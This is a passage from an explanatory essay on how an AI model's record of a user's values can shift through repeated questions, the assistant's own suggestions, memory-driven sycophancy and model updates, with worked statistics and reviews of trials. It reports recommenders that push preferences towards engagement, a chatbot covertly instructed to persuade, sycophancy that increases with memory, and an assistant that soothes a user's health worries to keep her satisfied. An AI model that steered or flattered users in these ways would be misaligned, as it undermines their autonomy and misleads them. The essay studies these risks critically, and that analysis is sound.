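share of these rises due to asking = (30 − 20) / 30 = 1/3

So there is a one in three chance that a user in the monthly group who rose by 2 points would not have done so otherwise. If asking also holds some people back, for example because they see the drawbacks of a career more clearly, it must have caused more rises than the surplus of 10 percentage points. The share of rises caused by asking could then be anywhere from a third to all of them. An assistant can use this range as a starting estimate, but the experiment doesn't show which users rose because they were asked.

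### Choosing at random which topics to ask about

An experiment can also compare topics within a single user. Suppose the assistant follows 20 topics, such as career advancement, free time, thrift and the treatment of farm animals. It asks about 10 of them, chosen at random, every fortnight, and about the other 10 only at the start and end. Random selection matters because otherwise the assistant would ask most about whatever the user already rates highly.

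Over six months, the ratings of the frequent topics rise by 0.9 points on average and those of the rare topics by 0.5. The 0.5 contains whatever happened to all her ratings, such as a good mood in July or a more generous use of the scale. The estimated effect of the extra questions is

0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points

The shifts will vary a lot from topic to topic. A standard deviation of 1.5 points is realistic, since two answers with an error of 1 point each already produce 1.4. The standard error of the estimate is then

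1.5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.67

The effect could plausibly be anything from about −0.9 to 1.7 points, so this user's results don't show that asking affected her. An effect in one person would have to be nearly 1.9 points for the assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The assistant would need about 440 topics to detect an effect of 0.4 points in her alone.

Pooling users is more practical. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent level requires a standard error 2.8 times smaller than the effect. If all users respond alike, the number needed is

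(2.8 × 0.67 / 0.4)² ≈ 22 users

These 22 people provide 440 changes in ratings, the same number that 440 users provided in the two-group experiment. If the effect varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about 34 people are needed.

With the pooled results, the assistant can improve its estimate for one person. Suppose the average effect across users is 0.1 points and effects vary between users with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate from her own ratings, 0.4 points, has a variance of 0.67², or 0.45, so it gets a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45) ≈ 0.36. The best guess for her is then 0.1 + 0.36 × (0.4 − 0.1) ≈ 0.2 points. This is still an average over her topics, so it doesn't show how asking affected her career rating in particular. A user whose ratings rise on some topics and fall on others because of the questions would appear unaffected.

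The method also assumes that asking about one topic doesn't change her ratings of the others, which is doubtful for values. If fortnightly questions about her career also make her think about pay, one of the topics she is rarely asked about, both ratings rise and the difference between them shrinks. With a true effect of 0.6 points on the frequent topics and a spillover of 0.2 on the rare ones, the estimate would still be 0.4. When topics compete, the estimate is too high. If asking about her career raises that rating by 0.3 and lowers her rating of free time by 0.1, the estimate is 0.4 instead of 0.3.

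As a precaution, the company can randomly assign related topics as a group, so that career, pay and working hours all land in the same half. This leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the company needs more users. It could also measure spillover directly by giving some users no fortnightly questions. If their ratings on the rare topics change differently from the ratings that users in the experiment give the same topics, the frequent questions have spilled over.

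Some effects of asking spread to every topic. A user who becomes more candid, or learns what a 6 means, will also change her answers on topics she is rarely asked about, so the comparison cancels these effects, just as it cancels the effect of her good mood. It also misses the effect of first being asked about a topic, because the assistant asks about all 20 at the start. The company could measure that effect by leaving a few topics out until the end, but without starting ratings, it could compare those topics only across users.

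### Changed values or changed answers

Every experiment so far shows how asking changed the ratings, but not whether it changed the user's values or only how she reports them. Bach (2021), in *A methodological framework for the analysis of panel conditioning effects*, points out that a survey can change both at once, in opposite directions. If the two changes cancelled out, even a perfect experiment would find no effect on the ratings.

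A measure that doesn't rely on the person's word can help. In a Dutch trial that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, inactive patients who had filled in a 13-page questionnaire twice had 1.7 times the odds of later reporting that they met physical activity guidelines, compared with people who had not filled it in. However, neither their reported minutes of moderate exercise nor their motion sensor readings rose. This looks more like a change in reporting than in exercise, but fewer than 10 per cent of participants wore the sensor, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

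An assistant can't measure values directly, but it can test for particular kinds of reporting change by assigning users to groups at random. To find out whether people give a 6 in order to receive job leads, it could tell a random half of its users that their next rating won't affect what they receive for a month, and keep that promise. If this half gives lower ratings, some users in the other half are giving higher ratings to get the leads. To test for approval-seeking, the assistant could have a random half answer on a form it never sees. If either test finds no difference between the halves, that rules out only the motive being tested. Greater candour, for instance, would affect ratings in both halves, so neither test would detect it.

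If the topics asked about every fortnight are still ahead six months after those questions stop, habit and short-lived attention become less likely explanations. The lead could still come from either a new ambition or a lasting willingness to admit an old one.

### Consent and the price of not asking

These experiments deliberately vary something that may change what a person wants, which is a reason to ask users for permission rather than treat them as routine product tests. Users should know that the assistant varies its questions at random to test whether the questions affect people, and that they can decline without losing any features.

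The explanation may affect the results, since someone who knows that the assistant is watching for changes may try to keep her answers steady. The company can limit this by describing the method at the start and naming the frequent topics only at the end. People who agree to take part may also react to questions differently from people who refuse, so the estimate is more reliable for those who take part.

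Withholding questions loses the user little time on average. In the earlier calculation for the career question, skipping a check at three months loses nothing on average, and leaving the topic alone for a full six months loses 7.4 − 4 = 3.4 minutes. For some topics, though, the worst case matters more than the average. An assistant that buys food should not decide at random whether to ask about allergies. The same applies to asking for permission to send emails or spend money.

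The larger burden is the number of questions. Over 26 weeks, the assistant would ask about each frequent topic 14 times and each rare topic twice. That makes 160 ratings, compared with 21 questions in the ordinary six-month schedule. A lighter experiment would keep the ordinary schedule and use the lottery only to add two extra questions on some minor topics. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of questions, 2 extra questions would produce a sixth of the effect of 12, and the company would need 36 times as many users to detect it, or about 800. That is still a small number for a large company, and no single user would notice much difference.

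Users will sometimes raise a topic from the rare group themselves. The assistant should respond, but it should still count the topic as rare when it analyses the results. Moving it to the frequent group would skew that group toward subjects already on users' minds, which is the bias that random assignment was meant to prevent.

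## When the assistant acts on what it has recorded

Unlike a survey institute, an assistant acts on its estimate of a person. The courses and job leads it sends our user may change what she wants, and her next remarks then enter the user model as new evidence about her. Questions alone can change people too, but the assistant's influence also depends on what the user model already contains. If the model wrongly records that she wants something, the assistant's suggestions can help lead her to want it.

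### How a wrong estimate can come true

Suppose our user's real rating of career advancement is 5 and the assistant's estimate is 4. The assistant shows her fewer openings and more ways to protect her evenings, and each month she moves 10 per cent of the way towards the estimate. The assistant also learns from her, so each month its estimate moves 30 per cent of the way towards her real rating. Her answers contain no error and nothing else in her life changes:

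her value next month = her value + 0.1 × (estimate − her value)

estimate next month = estimate + 0.3 × (her value − estimate)

| Month | Her value | Estimate | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.90 | 4.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4.84 | 4.48 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 4.59 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 4.72 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0.00 |

The user's answer and the assistant's prediction both settle at 4.75. The assistant closed three quarters of the one-point gap, and the user closed the rest by moving towards the assistant's mistake. A builder who tracks how well the assistant predicts the user's answers will see the error fall from a full point to zero and may conclude that the assistant has learned the user's original values, but rising accuracy doesn't show that.

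If she moves a share a of the gap each month and the estimate moves a share b, she ends up moving a / (a + b) of the way to the original wrong estimate. This conflicts with the earlier advice on noise. An assistant that moves its estimate only 20 per cent of the way to each new answer is less easily misled by a bad week, but it keeps a wrong estimate for longer, and she would move a third of the way to it. If the assistant moved 46 per cent of the way each time, she would move only 18 per cent. One solution is for the assistant to spend three months learning before it acts on its estimate. The gap would then already be down to 0.34 points, and she would move by less than a tenth of a point.

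The example also assumes that nothing draws her back to 5, although the panel studies suggest that most people's answers vary around a fairly fixed position. If she also moved 5 per cent of the way back to 5 each month, both numbers would eventually reach 5, but slowly. Her value would fall to a low of about 4.80 after five months and still be 4.83 after a year, when the prediction error would be below 0.03.

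### Formal models of preferences that a system can influence

The user's half of this example comes from research on recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or products for people. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three findings from psychology into equations. In their version of the *mere-exposure effect*, a person's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows, which is the rule used above. They cite an experiment in which each extra viewing of an invented product raised ratings of its proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity.

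Their other two rules make different predictions. Under *hedonic adaptation*, enjoyment returns to a baseline whatever the system shows. Under *operant conditioning*, people move towards things that turn out better than they expected and away from things that turn out worse. So a series of course suggestions might make our user keener on promotion, have no lasting effect, or put her off promotion if the first course is dull. Curmei and colleagues don't claim any of the rules fits real users well, so a builder can't assume influence always pulls a user towards the estimate.

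A recommender may also score better by changing what people like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that the usual measures of success ignore changes in preferences. A system that completely changed what someone liked would still score well as long as the person kept clicking. In their simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next click did the same to a lesser degree, so this drift doesn't require long-term planning.

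Their remedy is to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, and to compare this with how preferences would develop if the system showed items at random. They call the changes in the random case "natural preference shifts", and they penalise a recommender for causing shifts that differ greatly from these. The penalty worked in their tests, but the tests used simulated users whose preferences followed rules the researchers had chosen.

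Carroll, Foote and colleagues extended the idea to AI systems in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The standard mathematical model of a decision-maker, the Markov decision process, scores results with one fixed reward function. In their *Dynamic Reward* version, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

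Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each later one +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him. A system that uses only his initial preferences won't show him any. But if he had started as a believer, that system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, a problem the researchers call "reward lock-in". They compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best action was to do nothing.

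In the two-line example, nobody rewards the assistant for moving our user. But if a company trained an assistant to reduce its prediction error over several months, the quarter of the gap that closed because she moved toward the estimate would count as success, just like the three quarters that closed because the estimate moved toward her.

More recent work builds on these models. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations whose norms are changing, rather than one user. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline policy. Such a limit requires an estimate of how the person would have changed under the baseline, which one user's record can't provide.

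### What trials lasting days or weeks have found

The 10 per cent in the example is invented. No trial seems to have measured how much an assistant's picture of a user changes the user to fit it, but several randomised trials have tested related effects, and most of the effects they found were small.

The longest experiment lasted eight weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. Some participants then received a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. Their attitudes moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. In another group, a single conversation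 in which a chatbot argued openly moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also asked all participants about basic income every week and found no sign that the effect of the hidden persuasion was building up.

The career scale has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so our user's quarter-point shift is about 0.14 standard deviations. That is four times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion but well under half the effect of one open argument. The example is therefore pessimistic if the assistant only drops hints, but may not be if it regularly discusses her career with her.

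The effect was weak partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in that group never saw it mentioned. An assistant that plans someone's week will touch on her career much more often. However, participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and their views changed no more.

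In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So influence can last at least that long when the user and the chatbot discuss the subject.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and decided at random whether the chatbot could use their earlier conversations. This access made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot.

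Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot each day in all three groups, and personalisation didn't speed this up or affect their confidence in their own abilities. But the number of personal details people shared grew faster with the version that had a memory. People also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire.

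Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes seen in every group to repeated exposure to the chatbot. But all participants also filled in a questionnaire every day, and no group answered it without also using a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of five days of conversation from ordinary panel conditioning.

How the assistant responds seems to matter more than its memory. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, in which the chatbots kept no memory between sessions. People who used a sycophantic chatbot, which actively affirmed their views, were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends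 and family. The researchers found no effect on time spent with others, on intellectual humility or on how people rated themselves against the average person.

The four-week British trial also varied the assistant's manner by adjusting the model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, but these users were sadder when conversations ended. A company relying on first impressions would overestimate how much people would like such an assistant a month later. The groups being compared answered the same questions equally often, so panel conditioning should largely cancel out.

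None of these trials lasted six months or measured what people wanted from their own lives. Their results suggest that large, rapid shifts in a user's values are unlikely, but none of them would have detected a gradual shift of a few hundredths of a point a month.

### Memory, ratings and agreement

An assistant can also use what it knows about a user to agree with her more. *PersistBench* (2026) defines *memory-induced sycophancy* as a reply that is biased towards the user's stored beliefs or traits when the question calls for a neutral answer. If our user asks whether the senior post is a good job, a neutral reply would mention the long hours. An assistant with "ambitious" in its memory might leave them out. She would then probably sound keener on the job in her next message, and the "ambitious" entry would look better supported.

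Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had several models answer requests for personal advice with and without this background. A memory profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. All these models are now old, but the variation suggests that memory doesn't inevitably cause sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and also found that they can increase sycophancy.

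Learning from ratings can have a similar effect. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues *fine-tuned* a model (trained an existing model further) on ratings that the participants had given two years earlier. One version learned from each person's own ratings and another from everyone's pooled ratings. The participants compared both with the original model and with a model that received a written description of the user.

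People preferred both fine-tuned versions to the original, but the personal version beat the pooled one by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The model with the written description did worse than the original, largely because its replies were shorter. An AI grader rated the fine-tuned versions as more sycophantic than the original (by 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 10) and more relationship-seeking (by 0.63 points). Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait. Since these figures combine the personal and pooled versions, the increase can't be attributed to personal tailoring. Learning from what people reward may be enough to cause it, so an assistant that keeps learning from a user's thumbs up could develop the same traits.

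Some of this apparent sycophancy may only be tact. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite comments that told people they had behaved badly, so that the comments acknowledged the other person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the new versions scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy. The scores in PRISM-X may have the same weakness. The results from Jain and colleagues are less vulnerable to it, because their AI judge checked whether a reply found any fault with the user.

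Removing personalisation altogether would tend to give users replies they like less. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, modelled people's tastes from 128,317 votes between pairs of AI replies. They estimated that a system that picked the best of ten models' replies using only the user's question would beat the best single model 54 per cent of the time, rising to 65 per cent if it also used the user's tastes. The calculation treats tastes as fixed, so it leaves out any harm from changing them.

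Asking users about their preferences may change the users, but the PRISM-X participants found it more acceptable than inferring those preferences. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods that rely on explicit ratings and stated preferences at 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or demographics.

### Checking whether the assistant has moved the user

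The easiest check copies Jain and colleagues' design. For a sample of requests, the company generates one reply with the user model and one without it, then compares the advice rather than the tone. A tailored reply that recommends a course near our user's home is harmless. But if the tailored reply urges her to apply for the senior post while the untailored one advises her to wait, and nothing in her circumstances explains the difference, the user model is steering the advice. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could look for hidden persuasion by testing whether a chatbot's replies to the same prompts change over time.

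Comparing replies shows what the assistant is telling her. Finding out whether it has changed her requires a *neutral probe*, a question or choice that does not depend on what the user model contains. Once a quarter, the assistant could offer her six ways to spend a free Saturday, drawn at random from a fixed list, before it makes any tailored suggestions that day. This is a small-scale version of the random recommender that Carroll and colleagues used as their baseline.

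The builder needs a probe from before the tailoring began as well as a later one. In the two-line example, a perfect probe in month 12 would give 4.75, which matches the estimate, so the assistant would appear to have made no mistake. Even with both probes, a fall of 0.25 points in one user is much smaller than the typical error of a single answer, and it could have an outside cause.

Comparing many users is more practical. The company can pick some at random, with their permission, and have the assistant record their career ratings for six months without acting on them. It should then measure how far each user in both groups moved towards the estimate the assistant held at the start. Comparing only the groups' average ratings could miss the effect, because some estimates are too high and others too low, so acting on them could raise some users' ratings and lower others', leaving the average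 unchanged.

Some users will move toward the estimate even without influence, because an unusually high or low first answer tends to be followed by one closer to the estimate. Only the extra movement in the tailored group is evidence of influence. If every initial estimate were wrong by a point and users behaved as in the example, the extra movement would be about 0.25 points. If six-month changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the company would need about 565 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

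### When the company replaces the underlying model

After an update, the language model that turns our user's conversations into entries may produce different entries from the same words. Version labels on the entries show when this could have happened, but not how much difference it made.

The best evidence comes from AI models that grade written work. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) examined five changes of model version in essay grading. All five shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The largest shift would have made a group of students seem to decline when their writing hadn't changed. Calibrating the models against essays graded by people removed this false decline.

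In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three models that scored research proposals, and distinguished three faults that need different repairs. An average shift is the easiest to repair. The table gives examples of these faults in a user model.

| What changes | How it might look in a user model | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| All readings shift by about the same amount | Every user seems half a point more ambitious overnight | Adjust for the shift |
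| The new model weighs the evidence differently | Some users rise and others fall, with no change in what they say | Reread old conversations with the new model |
| The new model gives nearly everything the same reading | Differences between users, or between months, disappear | Don't use the new model for this task |

The third fault occurred when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1. The new version gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each, so a builder who read only the justifications would not have noticed the fault.

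A model may change even when its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports results from the same test on one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The effect was strong in May but exactly zero in all eight June runs. The researchers confirmed that the test and model name had not changed, and they attribute the difference to an unannounced update. A fault in the testing software could also explain the zeros.

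The direct check is to reread old conversations. Suppose the old model read our user's January conversations as a 4, and the new one reads her July conversations as a 6. The company runs the January conversations through the new model and gets 5.5. Then

6 − 4 = (6 − 5.5) + (5.5 − 4) = 0.5 + 1.5

Three quarters of her apparent rise came from the new model. Subtracting the average shift across all users wouldn't reliably fix her record. Zhang and Yang found that a single conversion from old scores to new ones could correct the average but removed less than 8 per cent of the differences between individual proposals. The company therefore has to reread her conversations, which it can't do if it has kept only the summaries or she has deleted the originals.

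Before each replacement, the company can also test the new model on a fixed set of conversations from users who have agreed to this. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change needed about 100. The test that Zhang and Yang recommend takes about 200 gradings and is meant to show which of the three faults has occurred. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises setting the pass mark in advance. Under its procedure, researchers continue if a standard measure of agreement has moved by less than 0.05, and otherwise investigate or return to the old model. These numbers come from other tasks. Inferring someone's values from casual conversation is less well defined than grading an essay, so it may need a larger test set.

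Rereading corrects for how the new model interprets conversations, but the new model also talks to the user. If it praises ambition more warmly than the old one did, she may start saying different things once she is switched, and either model would record the difference. To measure this effect, the company can switch a random group of users to the new model a few weeks before the rest, then have one model read both groups' conversations.

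## Deciding which changes to follow and how to record them

Suppose the company has ruled out a software change as the cause of our user's rise from 4 to 6, and the rise looks likely to last. The assistant still has to decide whether to plan her weeks around the 6.

Temporary variation should not alter the stored value, though it can affect what the assistant does that day. If a user has had a bad week, the assistant might keep her Friday evening free without recording that she has lost interest in her career. The assistant also should not record a change in how she reports her values as a change in the values themselves, but sometimes the older answer is the wrong one. If she wanted promotion all along and has only now admitted it, the assistant should raise its estimate of how much she wants it from 4 to 6 and label the entry a correction, not a change. If she gives a 6 to get job leads,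 it should keep the 4 and offer her the leads anyway.

The assistant should normally follow outside change. The main exception is when a user has given an instruction meant to bind their own later choices. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food. Her new request doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because she gave the earlier instruction for this very situation. When a user gives such an instruction, the assistant can avoid some of these conflicts by asking how they would like to be able to cancel it.

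Induced change is harder, because a question can help someone work out what she values or push her towards a tidy or respectable answer.

### When the question helps to make the answer

*Constructive Alignment* reviews decision-making research suggesting that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. Slovic found that people's apparent preferences depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Kahneman and Tversky found that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are identical. Making a choice can also change what a person wants afterwards, mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

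If our user had no view on farm animals in January, the assistant's question did not displace an older view, and it would be odd to protect her from the view she then formed. But the same research weakens the case for trusting her newest answer. If a different question format would have produced a different answer, the newest one is not more truly hers just because it came last. The same problem arose in the kidney study, where participants simplified their choices over time, which could have meant either fatigue or clearer thinking.

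Some people also have no settled ranking to report. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns about systems that steer people who have not yet formed a preference into the careers the systems are programmed to rank highest. This is another reason to let our user answer "no settled view".

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. To tell these apart, they collect several criteria from other writers rather than giving a single test. Colburn objects to covert influence because people who did not notice it cannot correctly understand why they want what they want. This criterion permits learning but rules out induced addiction. Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Thaler criticises techniques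 that serve whoever uses them at the expense of the people they affect.

A monthly career question that our user knows about and can switch off meets these standards fairly well, unless the company earns commission on courses and has noticed that asking the question sells more of them, in which case it meets them poorly.

Franklin and colleagues also discuss *preference-change preferences*, people's wishes about how their preferences form. An assistant can ask about these directly. In the first week, it could explain that repeated questions sometimes change what people want and ask our user what it should do if that seems to be happening.

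### Latest, earlier or endorsed values

The best argument for following her latest values is that she has to live with the assistant's decisions now. An assistant that overrules her answer of 6 because of how she arrived at it treats her as if she doesn't know her own mind. People's wants also tend to become more refined with experience.

The strongest objection is that this rule rewards whoever changed Alice. In another version of her story, her assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up happy with her diet and approves of the influence, although at the start she would have been horrified by it. Carroll and colleagues say that judging everything by a person's final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence them.

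The assistant's later influence cannot have produced a user's earlier values, which is a reason to follow them. But following them can lock people in, as it would Bob if he had started out believing conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them at the start. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* argues more broadly that an assistant that holds people to their present values may keep them from having experiences that would transform what they value. It draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on such experiences.

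The same paper cites Pettigrew's proposal to weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Past values would then not decide the matter alone, but the assistant would have to choose the weights and predict a future self whom its own actions might shape. Measurement could also have affected the January answer. If our user had never thought about advancement before, the first question helped to produce the 4.

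An assistant that follows the values she endorses tells her how the change may have come about and asks whether she stands by it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a constraint of this kind, under which a system should not leave people wishing later that it had taken another readily available course. This approach preserves her authority over her own life and rules out influence that works only while she is unaware of it.

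The most serious objection is that a user who endorses a change may be judging it by the values it gave her. She may also not notice that she has changed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with language models that made no recommendations and left the decision to them. Their values still shifted on average towards a more personal focus, and their favourable opinions of the conversations did not reflect the shift. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also suggests that users may not notice such influence. It cites an earlier study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias.

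Calm reflection isn't a neutral standard either. Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. The assistant also rarely knows what caused a particular user's change. It can honestly tell her, "I've asked you about this six times, and asking can affect how people answer," but not that the questions made her ambitious.

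For induced changes, the best rule is still to follow the ones the user endorses. This lets her reject influence she resents, unlike following her latest answer, and keep changes she accepts, unlike following her earlier one. But the assistant shouldn't rely on a single endorsement. The value shift in *Deflecting the Value Compass* was temporary, so one safeguard is to stop asking about the subject for a few months and then check whether she still holds the view. If the assistant suspects that it influenced her, it should also pause tailored suggestions.

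The user's own account of a change also helps in deciding whether to follow it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes instructions for telling value distortion from legitimate development in conversations with AI. Signs of legitimate development include pushing back before reaching a view, saying "I've decided", and holding a view that fits one's deeper commitments. Signs of distortion include feeling "talked into" a position and later rejecting it. These instructions count a case as distortion only if the user connects her regret to the AI, so they would miss distortion in anyone who never notices the AI's influence.

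A new answer's fit with the user's deeper commitments is also an imperfect sign. If our user wants a promotion to support her family, but the hours would keep her away from them, the assistant should point out the conflict. But some worthwhile changes begin by conflicting with old commitments, so the assistant should talk to her about the conflict rather than treat it as a reason to reject her new answer.

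### What too much caution costs

A builder might respond to these objections by following no change until the case is clear. Carroll and colleagues examine a strict version of this idea, in which a system may act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to hold. *Constructive Alignment* objects that this rule would often recommend doing nothing, since doing nothing always passes. An assistant that already plans someone's week has no neutral option, because if it keeps using the January rating, it is following her earlier values by default.

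HorizonBench measures how often AI models follow outdated preferences. Li and colleagues gave 25 models six months of conversations with simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user, and asked which of five replies suited the user now. Some preferences had changed after a life event that the user mentioned without stating the new preference. For example, a restaurant owner who had wanted comforting stories came to prefer step-by-step plans. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies matched the old preference.

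The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which was possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history. All 25 models chose the outdated reply too often. On average, it made up 29.2 per cent of their errors, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were evenly spread.

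That is a small excess. The models were also only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had other causes. A further test, with 200 questions about changed preferences, gives better evidence about updating. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5 and 63.5 per cent with the full history, and did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points.

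So the models could often use a new preference once the user had stated it, but failed to infer it from the event. A standard keyword search of the history didn't solve this, because it found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5 per cent of questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size did. A conversation about a new job may not mention how someone likes to receive advice.

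These results don't justify inferring a new preference from every event. In HorizonBench, 59 per cent of the questions concern a changed preference. That is far more change than panel studies find in people's values over six months, or than the benchmark's own human survey found after planned events. A model tuned to score well on the benchmark could become too ready to revise its record of a real person's preferences. When our user mentions the senior post, the assistant should find out what the post means to her before concluding that she wants it.

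### Storing the change as well as the result

If one sentence about a change helps this much, the memory should include it. *TRANSMEM* (2026) describes a system that stores *transition records* alongside ordinary facts. Each record contains the old preference, the new one, the type of event, the reason for the change and the date the new preference takes effect. The system collects several possible signs of change before a language model compares them with the stored facts, so a single odd remark is less likely to trigger an update.

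The records helped moderately. On a benchmark of changing preferences, the system beat the next-best memory system by 4.84 points in one setting (69.26 against 64.42 per cent) and by 1.8 to 3.8 points in the other three. A version that stored facts without transitions did worse than the full system in every setting. However, a language model writes the reason in each record, and that reason may be wrong.

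A record also needs to show how long a preference is expected to last. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built histories for 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymised social-media interactions. They gave one point for each explicit signal, such as a like, and half a point for each implicit one, such as lingering on a post. A long-term preference needed 20 points from explicit signals or 50 from implicit ones, while a short-term interest, such as one related to a trip, needed 3. They treated isolated contradictions as noise. These thresholds were chosen for their own data, so another product would need different ones.

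Jiang and colleagues then tested eight combinations of models and memory methods. Scores ranged from 56.9 to 79.7 per cent on questions asked after a preference had changed or a short-term interest had ended. They were lower, from 44.9 to 60.3, for ranking recommendations before and after a short-term interest expired. GPT-5.5's score on the first set of questions depended heavily on the form of memory. It scored 79.7 with a short written memory, 73.1 with the full history and 56.9 with a memory that retrieved stored items by similarity.

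An assistant with an accurate record of a user's preferences can still make poor decisions. In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents delivery, shopping and travel tasks for 56 simulated users, whose preferences appeared, disappeared or shifted between tasks. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 50.3 per cent with the full history and 45.4 per cent with a memory it managed itself. When the researchers supplied the users' true preferences, the Claude models still averaged only 51.2 per cent.

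The agents also often failed to ask when they lacked information. The Claude models averaged 46.0 on ordinary personalised tasks but 27.4 on tasks where they had to notice that information was missing and get it by asking the user or searching. Stronger models have since appeared, but a builder should still set explicit rules for when to update and when to ask.

### A worked decision

Suppose our user gave a 4 in May and gives a 6 in July. At the 5 per cent a month assumed earlier, there is about a 10 per cent chance that her priorities have really shifted. The assistant estimates that a real shift would produce such a jump 60 per cent of the time. If nothing has really changed, passing variation and reporting change would produce one 15 per cent of the time. Then

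chance of a real change = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.060 / 0.195 ≈ 0.31

The jump has tripled the chance of a real change, but she still probably hasn't changed. Whether the assistant should update depends on what each mistake would cost. If it misses a real change, she may not hear about the senior post in time to apply. If it updates falsely, she receives a few unwanted job leads. Suppose the missed change costs three times as much:

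expected cost of updating = 0.69 × 1 = 0.69

expected cost of keeping the 4 = 0.31 × 3 ≈ 0.92

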